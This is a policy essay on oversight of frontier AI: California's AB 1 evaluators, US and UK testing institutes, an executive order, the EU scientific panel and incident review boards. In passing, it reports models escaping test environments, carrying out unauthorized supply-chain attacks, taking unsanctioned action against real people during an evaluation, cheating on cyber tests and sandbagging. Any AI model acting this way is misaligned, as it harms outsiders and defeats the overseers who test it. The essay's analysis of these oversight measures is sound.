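On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. The bill would rewrite SB 53 and require large developers to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers stationed inside the company. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill, lists the speaker of the Assembly as a co-author and the California Department of Justice as a co-sponsor.

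| | SB 53 | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| What makes a developer "large" | Revenue above $500 million a year | Spending above $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Report when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
| Outside reviewers | Only if the company wants them | Evaluators assigned by the state to large developers |
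| Emergency orders | None | Issued by OES |

AB 1 defines a large developer by its spending, instead of by its revenue as SB 53 does. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and no product could build models as dangerous as an established company's. It would escape SB 53's heavier duties but not AB 1's.

The state would assign the evaluators, so a company could not choose a lenient one or replace one who had written a critical report. This is the main difference from a plan Anthropic proposed in June 2026, which would have required developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in them, but let each developer choose the evaluator. As quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813, the plan would still have given the evaluator the company's risk report and system cards without redactions, access to its most capable models, and reasonable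 answers to relevant questions.

Anthropic's list is a useful minimum for judging AB 1's section on embedded evaluators, but it has gaps. It covers the risk report but not the test logs behind it, where an evaluator would find an incident that the company had described too mildly. "Most capable models" ought to include models still in training. Evaluators also need to be able to talk to engineers without a manager in the room.

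Who receives the evaluator's reports matters just as much. If they go to the company first, its lawyers have time to argue over the wording before the state sees anything. Sending each report to the company and OES at the same time would avoid this, and the company could send OES corrections afterwards. Payment raises a similar problem. If developers are to cover the cost, the state can collect a fee from them and pay the evaluators itself, as bank supervisors do.

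Evaluators who stay in one company for years may come to see its problems the way its staff do. Rotating them every two or three years would help, though each new evaluator would need months to learn how the company works. If the state placed several evaluators in a company, it could replace them one at a time.

AB 1 also expands the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the summer's loss-of-control incidents, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents much faster. A report written within 24 hours will often be incomplete or wrong, but SB 53 already lets companies amend their reports, and a sensible regulator would treat the first one as an alert. Shorter deadlines don't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed, such as the hacks that went undetected for months. An embedded evaluator who reads the logs might notice them, which is a reason to have evaluators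 as well as deadlines.

The bill would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. SB 53 requires companies to send the state a summary of any such assessment of internal use but lets them decide when to make one. The effect of the bill's requirement depends heavily on what counts as "use". OpenAI's models broke out during testing, and a company could argue that testing comes before internal use, so no assessment was due yet. The bill should probably count any run in which a model can act on other computer systems as use.

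OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Disclosure orders would give OES the first real right to information in the California laws, since it now receives only what companies send it. But OES could use this power only if an incident had happened and it knew about it. Evaluators and whistleblowers are the most likely to tell OES about an incident, and AB 1 would also protect them better.

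An enforceable order would also help OES avoid the DNFSB's problem. Since the Energy Department began withholding documents, the DNFSB has been able to do little more than complain to Congress. For OES to avoid this, the bill has to specify the consequences for a company that ignores an order and how quickly they take effect. If the company can withhold its logs during a year of litigation, OES will receive them too late to contain anything.

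The bill also proposes a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. Without one, OES could be as short of experts as the Attorney General would have been under SB 1047, and might have to rely on staff trained for floods and fires to assess an escaped model. A center with its own engineers could provide that expertise and compare what evaluators find at different companies, which no single evaluator can do.

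Some of the bill's provisions will change before any vote. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its authors to fix technical problems. The bill is milder than some competing proposals. SB 27, introduced the same day, would limit how much of their computing power developers could use for AI research. A ballot initiative described by the Legislative Analyst's Office would have created a commission with its own power to investigate and audit companies, certify evaluators and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion of a model's capabilities.

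### Objections to access

Companies worry most about trade secrets. Someone who has spent a year inside a frontier developer knows how it trains its models and which ideas failed, and a competitor would pay well for that knowledge. Anthropic's plan would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but would generally let them publish anything else, including criticism of the company. Evaluators would also say publicly whether the company's redactions were appropriate, which would help readers judge the redactions without seeing the removed material. Since a frontier developer proposed these terms for itself, it is hard to argue that trade secrets rule out access altogether. The plan doesn't solve the problem of evaluators leaving to work for a competitor. A ban on working for any frontier developer for a year or so after leaving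 seems worthwhile, even though it would deter some recruits.

Access can also make theft easier. Each evaluator's account gives hackers another possible way in, and a state office holding full incident reports would be an attractive target. SB 53 already requires OES to guard reports on internal use against unauthorized access, but reports are safest if they never leave the company. This favors embedded evaluators, who can read logs and test models on the company's own machines and send the state only their conclusions. OES would still need a right to the underlying records when it doubted a conclusion. Otherwise, it would depend on its evaluators as completely as it now depends on the companies.

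The cost would weigh most heavily on the smallest covered companies. If a team of ten evaluators costs $4 million a year, that is 4% of the research budget of a company just above AB 1's $100 million threshold, but only 0.04% for one that spends $10 billion. The threshold spares small companies the expense but puts a noticeable charge on those just over it, so a fee in proportion to spending would be fairer. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bill a gift to the biggest laboratories, and replies that its meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, which it would actively disadvantage.

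Business groups have also argued that California is moving too soon. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards for judging an auditor's work. Bennett warned that a registry without such standards would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, supported the bill at the same hearing and argued that businesses could not function without audited financial statements. The comparison is limited because AI auditors have no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors apply. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, worried that a separate California system would add to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still being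 developed. OpenAI nevertheless supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

The Chamber's criticism is a good reason not to treat a certificate as proof that a model is safe, but a much weaker reason to keep evaluators out. Even without an agreed standard, evaluators can notice that four break-ins appear in a log but not in the system card. Evaluators who have seen inside several companies will also be better able to write the standards that Bennett found missing.

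## Testing models before release: the government safety institutes

A government safety institute tests a model directly, so it can find abilities that the company never looked for, while an embedded evaluator learns about the model from the company's logs and staff. The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and by November 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British government set up its own institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, after the first international AI safety summit in 2023.

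Both institutes do detailed technical work that a part-time board could not do itself, which is roughly the role the NRC's staff play when they review a reactor before the ACRS writes its letter. But a company that wants to build a reactor must submit to the staff's review, whereas AI companies let the institutes test their models by voluntary agreement.

### How a test is arranged

In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, reported that CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. At least four of the five companies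 also work voluntarily with the UK institute.

The version of the model that a company gives testers need not be the final one. In November 2025, for example, the UK AI Security Institute reported on a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, its index of publications. Developers frequently give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A publicly available model will usually refuse to help someone break into a network, so testers cannot tell whether it is able to. Anyone who steals the model or finds a way around its refusals could use any such ability.

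Testers also need the ordinary version, to find out how well the safeguards work. In February 2026 the UK institute described an automated way to produce "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The method worked on the best-defended systems.

CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The UK institute covers these and more, including whether models can persuade people and whether they would sabotage AI safety research. CAISI can bring in experts from other agencies and test in classified settings, which probably helps when a test question would itself reveal weapons secrets.

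NIST does not promise testers a minimum number of days to test a model. It says the agreements are for sharing information and "driving voluntary product improvements", so a company that receives a bad report can fix the problem, dispute the finding or release the model unchanged.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

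The institute also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, starting with reconnaissance, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

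Mythos Preview could not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial controls.

The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders on duty and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. With only ten attempts, the three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

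Anthropic later gave the institute a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, this checkpoint took over "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could partly be luck, but no model had solved "Cooling Tower" before. So a test of one version can understate what a later version under the same name can do. If a statute gives testers access to "the model" before release, it should cover any later version that is materially more capable.

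In the same series of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. In September the institute reported that in simulations another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out supply-chain attacks that nobody had authorized, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its targets by tampering with software they rely on.

Neither post on Mythos Preview gives the number of days the tests took or names anything that Anthropic changed because of them. Anthropic released the model cautiously. At first only about 50 companies could use it, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and the research group Epoch AI reports that Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. But Anthropic could have made both decisions based on its own tests. Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating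 the danger, and pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and did not cause a catastrophe when it launched.

The tests are good evidence that an outside body can measure a dangerous ability before most people can use the model, but much weaker evidence that the measurement affects a release. To judge whether it does, the public would need to know what the institute told Anthropic privately and what Anthropic did about it.

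The tests can also help governments prepare for future open-weight models, however the company responds to the results. The UK institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, open-weight models that anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government that tests a closed model before release can therefore estimate the cyber abilities of the models anyone will be able to download about half a year later, and has that long to strengthen its own networks.

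In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks.

### Why a score can mislead

Tests quickly become too easy for new models. The UK institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its shorter cyber tasks, then calculates the longest tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that it had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview then succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, so the suite can no longer measure the upper limit of the model's abilities.

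The result also depends on how much computing the testers can afford. The AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens on the shorter tasks so that it could compare them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. On the simulated networks, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker with more money than the institute might therefore get more out of the same model. Short testing periods can also understate a model's ability, since testers with only a week may not find the tools and instructions that bring it out fully.

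Models can also distort their own test results. In July 2026 the UK institute reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer without breaking into the target looks more capable than it is. The opposite problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. In a 2025 exercise, the institute compared ten ways of detecting it.

A model has to recognize that it is being tested to behave differently during a test, and an experiment from April 2026 suggests that recognizing this may not be hard. The institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took some precautions to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment doesn't show that the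 agent would have changed its behavior, but a model that knew it was at a government laboratory would have the information it needed to do so.

The most serious failure, which harmed outsiders, occurred during a routine cyber evaluation at the UK institute. AI agents took what its incident report calls "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. The institute later examined why the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, and on October 1, 2026 it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. OpenAI and Anthropic had run into the same kind of trouble in the summer.

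The institute itself published an account of the incident. Other testing bodies may not do the same, so a drafter could apply the incident-reporting rules for companies to the government's testers as well.

### Executive Order 14409 and the secret framework

President Trump set up a federal testing program on June 2, 2026, with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and to design a voluntary framework for testing the strongest ones.

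The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

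The 30-day limit was a compromise. A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. A company that provides its model for 30 days with the safeguards off and one that provides a fully guarded model for three days would both have done what the order describes.

Under the order's text, the window ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although the law firm King & Spalding describes it as ending with public release. For a model like Mythos Preview, which went to a small group of companies first, the government would have had access before those companies did. Officials therefore see the model earlier, but the version the public eventually gets may be different.

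The order is narrower than CAISI's agreements because it covers models only on the basis of their cyber ability. A model that could help design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The section on testing requires the officials in charge to consult the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST, but it doesn't mention CAISI by name. BGR Group says the May draft didn't include this consultation. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the program might build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

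On August 3, the White House said the framework was final but did not release it, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The public also could not see the list of models likely to be covered or the date testing would begin, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

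Secrecy about the benchmark is reasonable, since a developer that had seen the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. The reason for keeping the start date and the terms of access secret is less clear. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether 30 days is typical or whether companies are taking part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

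The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance for new models, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it voluntary only "in form" because it sets up a lasting system for reviewing models before release. Companies may also face pressure from outside the order. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This gives developers in that position a strong reason to cooperate with testing, but only for as long as the administration keeps up the pressure.

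### How the UK institute lost access

In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute new models before release. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as explaining that the companies are American, so an American review should come first. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that the administration wanted to secure US systems before companies shared the models with partners.

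According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), the companies did not object to the administration's request, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration withdrew the request about two weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

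The episode was short, but a model can go from testing to release in two weeks. The UK institute is the better funded of the two and publishes more of its work, but it had no legal right to access the models. A British law might not have helped much, because the models were in the United States and the request came from the companies' own government.

### CAISI's budget, leaders and reports

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November. In April its director was hired and then fired within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

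CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center, so the public doesn't know who decided this. CAISI's agreements let it test models in private, and no law requires it to report what it finds.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that officials could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, since the center could gain money and still be unable to publish unwelcome results. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support.

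### Three proposals for a legal basis

A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would rename the center and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

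At $20 million, CAISI would have about a quarter of the UK institute's current funding. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The bill's main benefit is that a later administration could not abolish the center without going back to Congress. Roll Call's account does not mention any requirement for companies to submit models. A similar Senate bill by Todd Young, S 3952, would have the center develop voluntary testing standards.

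Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combined the plan for CAISI with rules for companies in their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework, as under California's SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements. A company with a bad CAISI test result would apparently face a fine only if it had also broken one of those requirements, for instance by ignoring its own framework.

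The draft would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it would turn the states' current minimum into "a federal ceiling". A state with stronger testing plans, such as California with its embedded evaluators, might have to give them up for a federal center that companies could still turn away.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework on October 7 that would make testing compulsory. NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including safeguards against models escaping their test environments. Government and private testers would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies met the standards. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee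 aide says that testing whether a model could help design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national security experts, while private testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators.

The framework has no legislative text and does not specify what happens to a company that fails testing. The aide said penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation. Until the drafters settle this, "required testing" could be enforced by anything from a fine for refusing access to a ban on release.

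| Measure | Status | Must companies accept government testing? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force since June 2026 | No | Nothing in the order |
| Obernolte's CAISI bill | Approved by a House committee | Apparently not | Apparently nothing |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Discussion draft | Apparently not | A fine only if the company broke a safety requirement |
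| Cantwell framework | Principles without bill text | Yes, continuously | Undecided, possibly civil or criminal penalties |

Other federal drafts would go further and let the government stop a release.

### The case for keeping testing voluntary

The Trump administration objects to AI oversight as overreach. When the order came out, the White House insisted in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models, since that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", King & Spalding reports. This is a reason not to let officials control what a model may output. It applies less clearly to testing whether a model can break into a network, particularly if the results are not binding.

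A more practical argument is that companies share more when sharing is voluntary. They already give CAISI unreleased models with the safeguards off, which are among the most sensitive things they own. If a law required this, their lawyers might dispute every request and hand over the minimum, and their staff might stop explaining how to get the best performance out of a model. CAISI completed its 40 evaluations without any power to compel companies to cooperate.

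Compulsory tests could also become outdated before the regulations were final. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a test that was hard when an agency proposed it would need tasks about six times as long to be equally hard a year later. Compulsory tests might also give false reassurance, because customers could take a pass as government approval, although the UK institute's own account of its simulated networks shows that a single result can prove little.

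Limited capacity is perhaps the best reason to delay mandatory testing. A center with $10 million a year and no permanent director could not test every frontier model by a legal deadline. If companies had to wait for its results, a staff shortage would hold up releases whether or not the models were dangerous; otherwise, many models would be released untested despite the requirement.

The practical arguments count against writing particular tests into law and against setting a deadline that CAISI cannot meet, but they count less against a right of access. A statute could require large developers to give CAISI access to each frontier model, with safeguards removed, for a minimum period of, say, 30 days, and let CAISI decide which models to test and how. Companies could still offer more than the minimum, as they do now. The statute should also specify whether CAISI may share a model with the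 UK institute, and who can overrule it, because in September companies withheld models from British testers after a request that had no legal force.

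## Publishing findings and obliging someone to reply

CAISI stopped publishing its research in 2026, and no law required it to give a reason. An advisory body has few ways to influence anyone besides publishing, so its statute needs to specify what it can publish and who must reply. The European Union has written detailed rules on both points for a scientific panel under its AI Act. Three boards in the United States had much less detailed rules, and two of them lost all their members in January 2025.

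### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. A scientific panel advises the office and national authorities, and can warn the office about dangerous models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works.

The Commission chooses members from people who answer a public call. It took applications from June to September 2025 and appointed 60 experts on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein should each have one to three members, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. Most members are academics, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh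 as chair, the European Commission reports.

A member may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect the member's independence. This rule doesn't mention contracts held by a member's employer, so someone from a research group that tests models for OpenAI could apparently serve. That person would have to declare the interest, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

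The Commission can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation gives it no power to dismiss members at will. This is better protection than SB 1047 offered. The two-year term weakens that protection, because a member who wants a second term depends on the Commission for reappointment.

### How the panel gets information

The panel cannot demand documents from a company. It has to ask the AI Office, which can have the Commission demand them.

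The request for information must come from a rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, and at least a third of the panel (20 of 60 members) must authorize it. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. The AI Office then weighs the request against the company's interest in protecting trade secrets. It has two weeks to decide, starting when it considers the request complete. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.

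If the AI Office agrees and the company supplies the documents, only the rapporteur and the members assigned to help, normally two, can read them, and only for a limited time. Keeping the documents from the other 57 members protects trade secrets, but it makes the panel's most important vote harder, because most of those voting on a warning might not have seen the evidence for it.

### What a qualified alert does

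A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the Act, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets that test. Providers of models that meet it have extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

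An alert needs the votes of a majority of the members, which is 31 if all 60 seats are full. It must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact at the company. Within two weeks of receiving everything it needs, the AI Office must evaluate the alert and decide whether to close it or start using the Commission's powers. These include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requesting changes. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use these powers but does not have to, even if the panel is unanimous.

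The two-week limit is much shorter than the 45 days the Secretary of Energy has to answer the DNFSB. But the Secretary must explain a final rejection to Congress, while the regulation doesn't require the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert. The omission is odd because the office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, a much smaller matter.

The regulation doesn't clearly require anyone to publish an alert either. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except where this would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. An alert might count as an opinion, but the publication rule doesn't mention alerts or decisions to close them. The AI Office also helps to run the secretariat, so the office that receives the panel's advice helps decide how much of it the public can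 read.

The lack of pay may also discourage alerts. Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides payment only for tasks the AI Office requests. A member who spent three weeks building a case that the office had overlooked a dangerous model would apparently receive only travel expenses.

### The panel's first six months

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission originally intended to rely on alerts for a year from August 2025, until it gained its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models. But it didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert for the first ten months. The Commission gained those powers on August 2, 2026, including fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that would use them.

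No qualified alert had become public by late November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* covers the panel's work up to November 23 and mentions none. An unpublished alert is possible because of the gap in the publication rules, but there is no sign of one.

The panel has influenced the Commission less formally. After a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping human control, it contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are harder to monitor. An alert would have added little here, because the AI Office already knew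 about the breaches. Alerts should matter more when the panel notices something the office has missed.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If it doesn't, an alert could identify a serious danger that the Commission has no power to address. An open letter described in Uuk's newsletter asks EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of models from the market. Its signatories also want the EU to be able to verify what companies report about themselves.

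The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, has fewer powers than the EU panel but gave its views in public sooner. It released a brief on the Hugging Face breach on September 21, more than two weeks before the EU panel's special meeting. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concluded that stopping this breach was "no assurance" that people could keep more capable systems under control. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and is also a member of the EU's. OpenAI does not have to answer the UN brief, but anyone can read it and ask OpenAI about it.

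### Three boards in the United States

The Cyber Safety Review Board studied major hacks much as crash investigators study plane accidents. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its members came from federal agencies and private companies. At a Senate hearing in 2024, the security executive Tarah Wheeler said that it "should be a critical line in our defenses" against Chinese and Russian attacks.

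The board published three reports. The first, in 2022, was about a flaw in Log4j, a piece of free software inside many other products. The second was about a loose group of young hackers called Lapsus$. The third, in April 2024, was about Chinese hackers who had broken into Microsoft's email service and read the mail of senior US officials. The board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

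The board had no subpoena power, and Microsoft did not have to reply. Two months later, though, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Among the three US bodies, this is the best evidence that publishing findings can get a reply from a company that has no legal duty to give one. But Microsoft was under pressure because the report named a single company, the victims included a cabinet member, and Congress called Smith to testify. The Log4j report made recommendations to the whole software industry, so no single company was under the same pressure.

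In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including this board. The board had begun to review Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, but lost its members before it could report. An executive order had created the board, so the administration could dismiss its members without a vote in Congress.

The department's AI Safety and Security Board ended the same way after less than a year. It first met in 2024 to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as well as civil rights advocates and public officials. In November 2024 the department published the board's main product, a framework of voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators.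 Those that did not adopt it did not have to explain why. Several of the companies it addressed had helped write it, which probably made it easier for them to accept but harder for the board to criticize them.

The National AI Advisory Committee has a firmer legal basis because Congress created it by law in January 2021. It is attached to the Commerce Department and advises the president on AI policy in general, from research funding to jobs. It published a first-year report in May 2023 and many shorter papers, including one in November 2023 that recommended a system for reporting harmful AI events. Abolishing the committee would take an act of Congress, but an administration can still ignore its advice or delay filling its seats.

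The president may have a little-known duty to respond to the committee's reports. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, when a presidential advisory committee submits a public report, the president or a delegate has one year to tell Congress what action will follow or why none will. The wording appears to cover the committee's reports to the president. However, the Act sets no penalty for failing to respond, and the model that prompted a recommendation may be out of use by the time a response is due.

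### The review board bill of November 2026

On November 18, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series* that members of both parties wanted a new board to review cyber and AI incidents. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents used by federal agencies. The next day, a group of House members formed a caucus on AI safety. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. After an incident, the caucus plans to bring developers, outside experts and officials together to brief lawmakers. A board could do this more reliably if the law required companies to take part.

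The record of the Cyber Safety Review Board suggests four tests for any bill of this kind.

- The trigger. The president, the Secretary of Homeland Security or the government's declaration of a major incident could start a review by the old board, so the administration largely controlled its agenda. A fixed trigger, such as any escape from a test environment that reaches an outside computer, would also cover incidents that embarrass the government, like the one at the UK institute.
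- Membership. A Google executive was the old board's deputy chair, although Google competes with Microsoft. A board with industry members needs a rule that makes them step aside when it reviews a rival.
- Access. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily. An AI company that expected an equally harsh report might not, so the board should be able to subpoena logs and witnesses.
- Reports. The Salt Typhoon review ended without a report. A bill could require the staff to publish what they have found if the board loses its members.

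### Reasons for secrecy

A board can publish a finding in full, with redactions or as a summary. Suppose it finds that a model got past a particular commercial security product and used a stolen password to reach an outside server in four of 500 test runs. The full report would name the product and list the steps. A redacted version would omit those details but still describe the use of a stolen password to reach an outside server, and how often it happened. A summary might mention only "rare boundary violations", as the invented company's system card did. A customer or legislator would get nearly all the information they need to judge the danger from the redacted version, but almost none from the summary.

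Redacting dangerous technical detail works well when the danger lies in the method, because readers can understand that a model got through a security product without knowing how. It works less well in biology, where an expert may learn a lot just from hearing which general approach worked. For such findings, the board may have to publish only that it found something, how serious it is and what the company should do about it.

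When a finding describes an unrepaired security flaw, delaying the details is usually better than redacting them permanently. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. A board could likewise leave those passages out of its report and restore them after a similar period.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because the company knows best what is secret and has an incentive to claim too much. The board can usually omit a model's size or training recipe without weakening a safety finding, but the number of failed safety tests may be the finding itself. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential. Legislators should therefore tell companies in advance, by statute, what the board may publish,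 and should not promise more secrecy than they intend to give.

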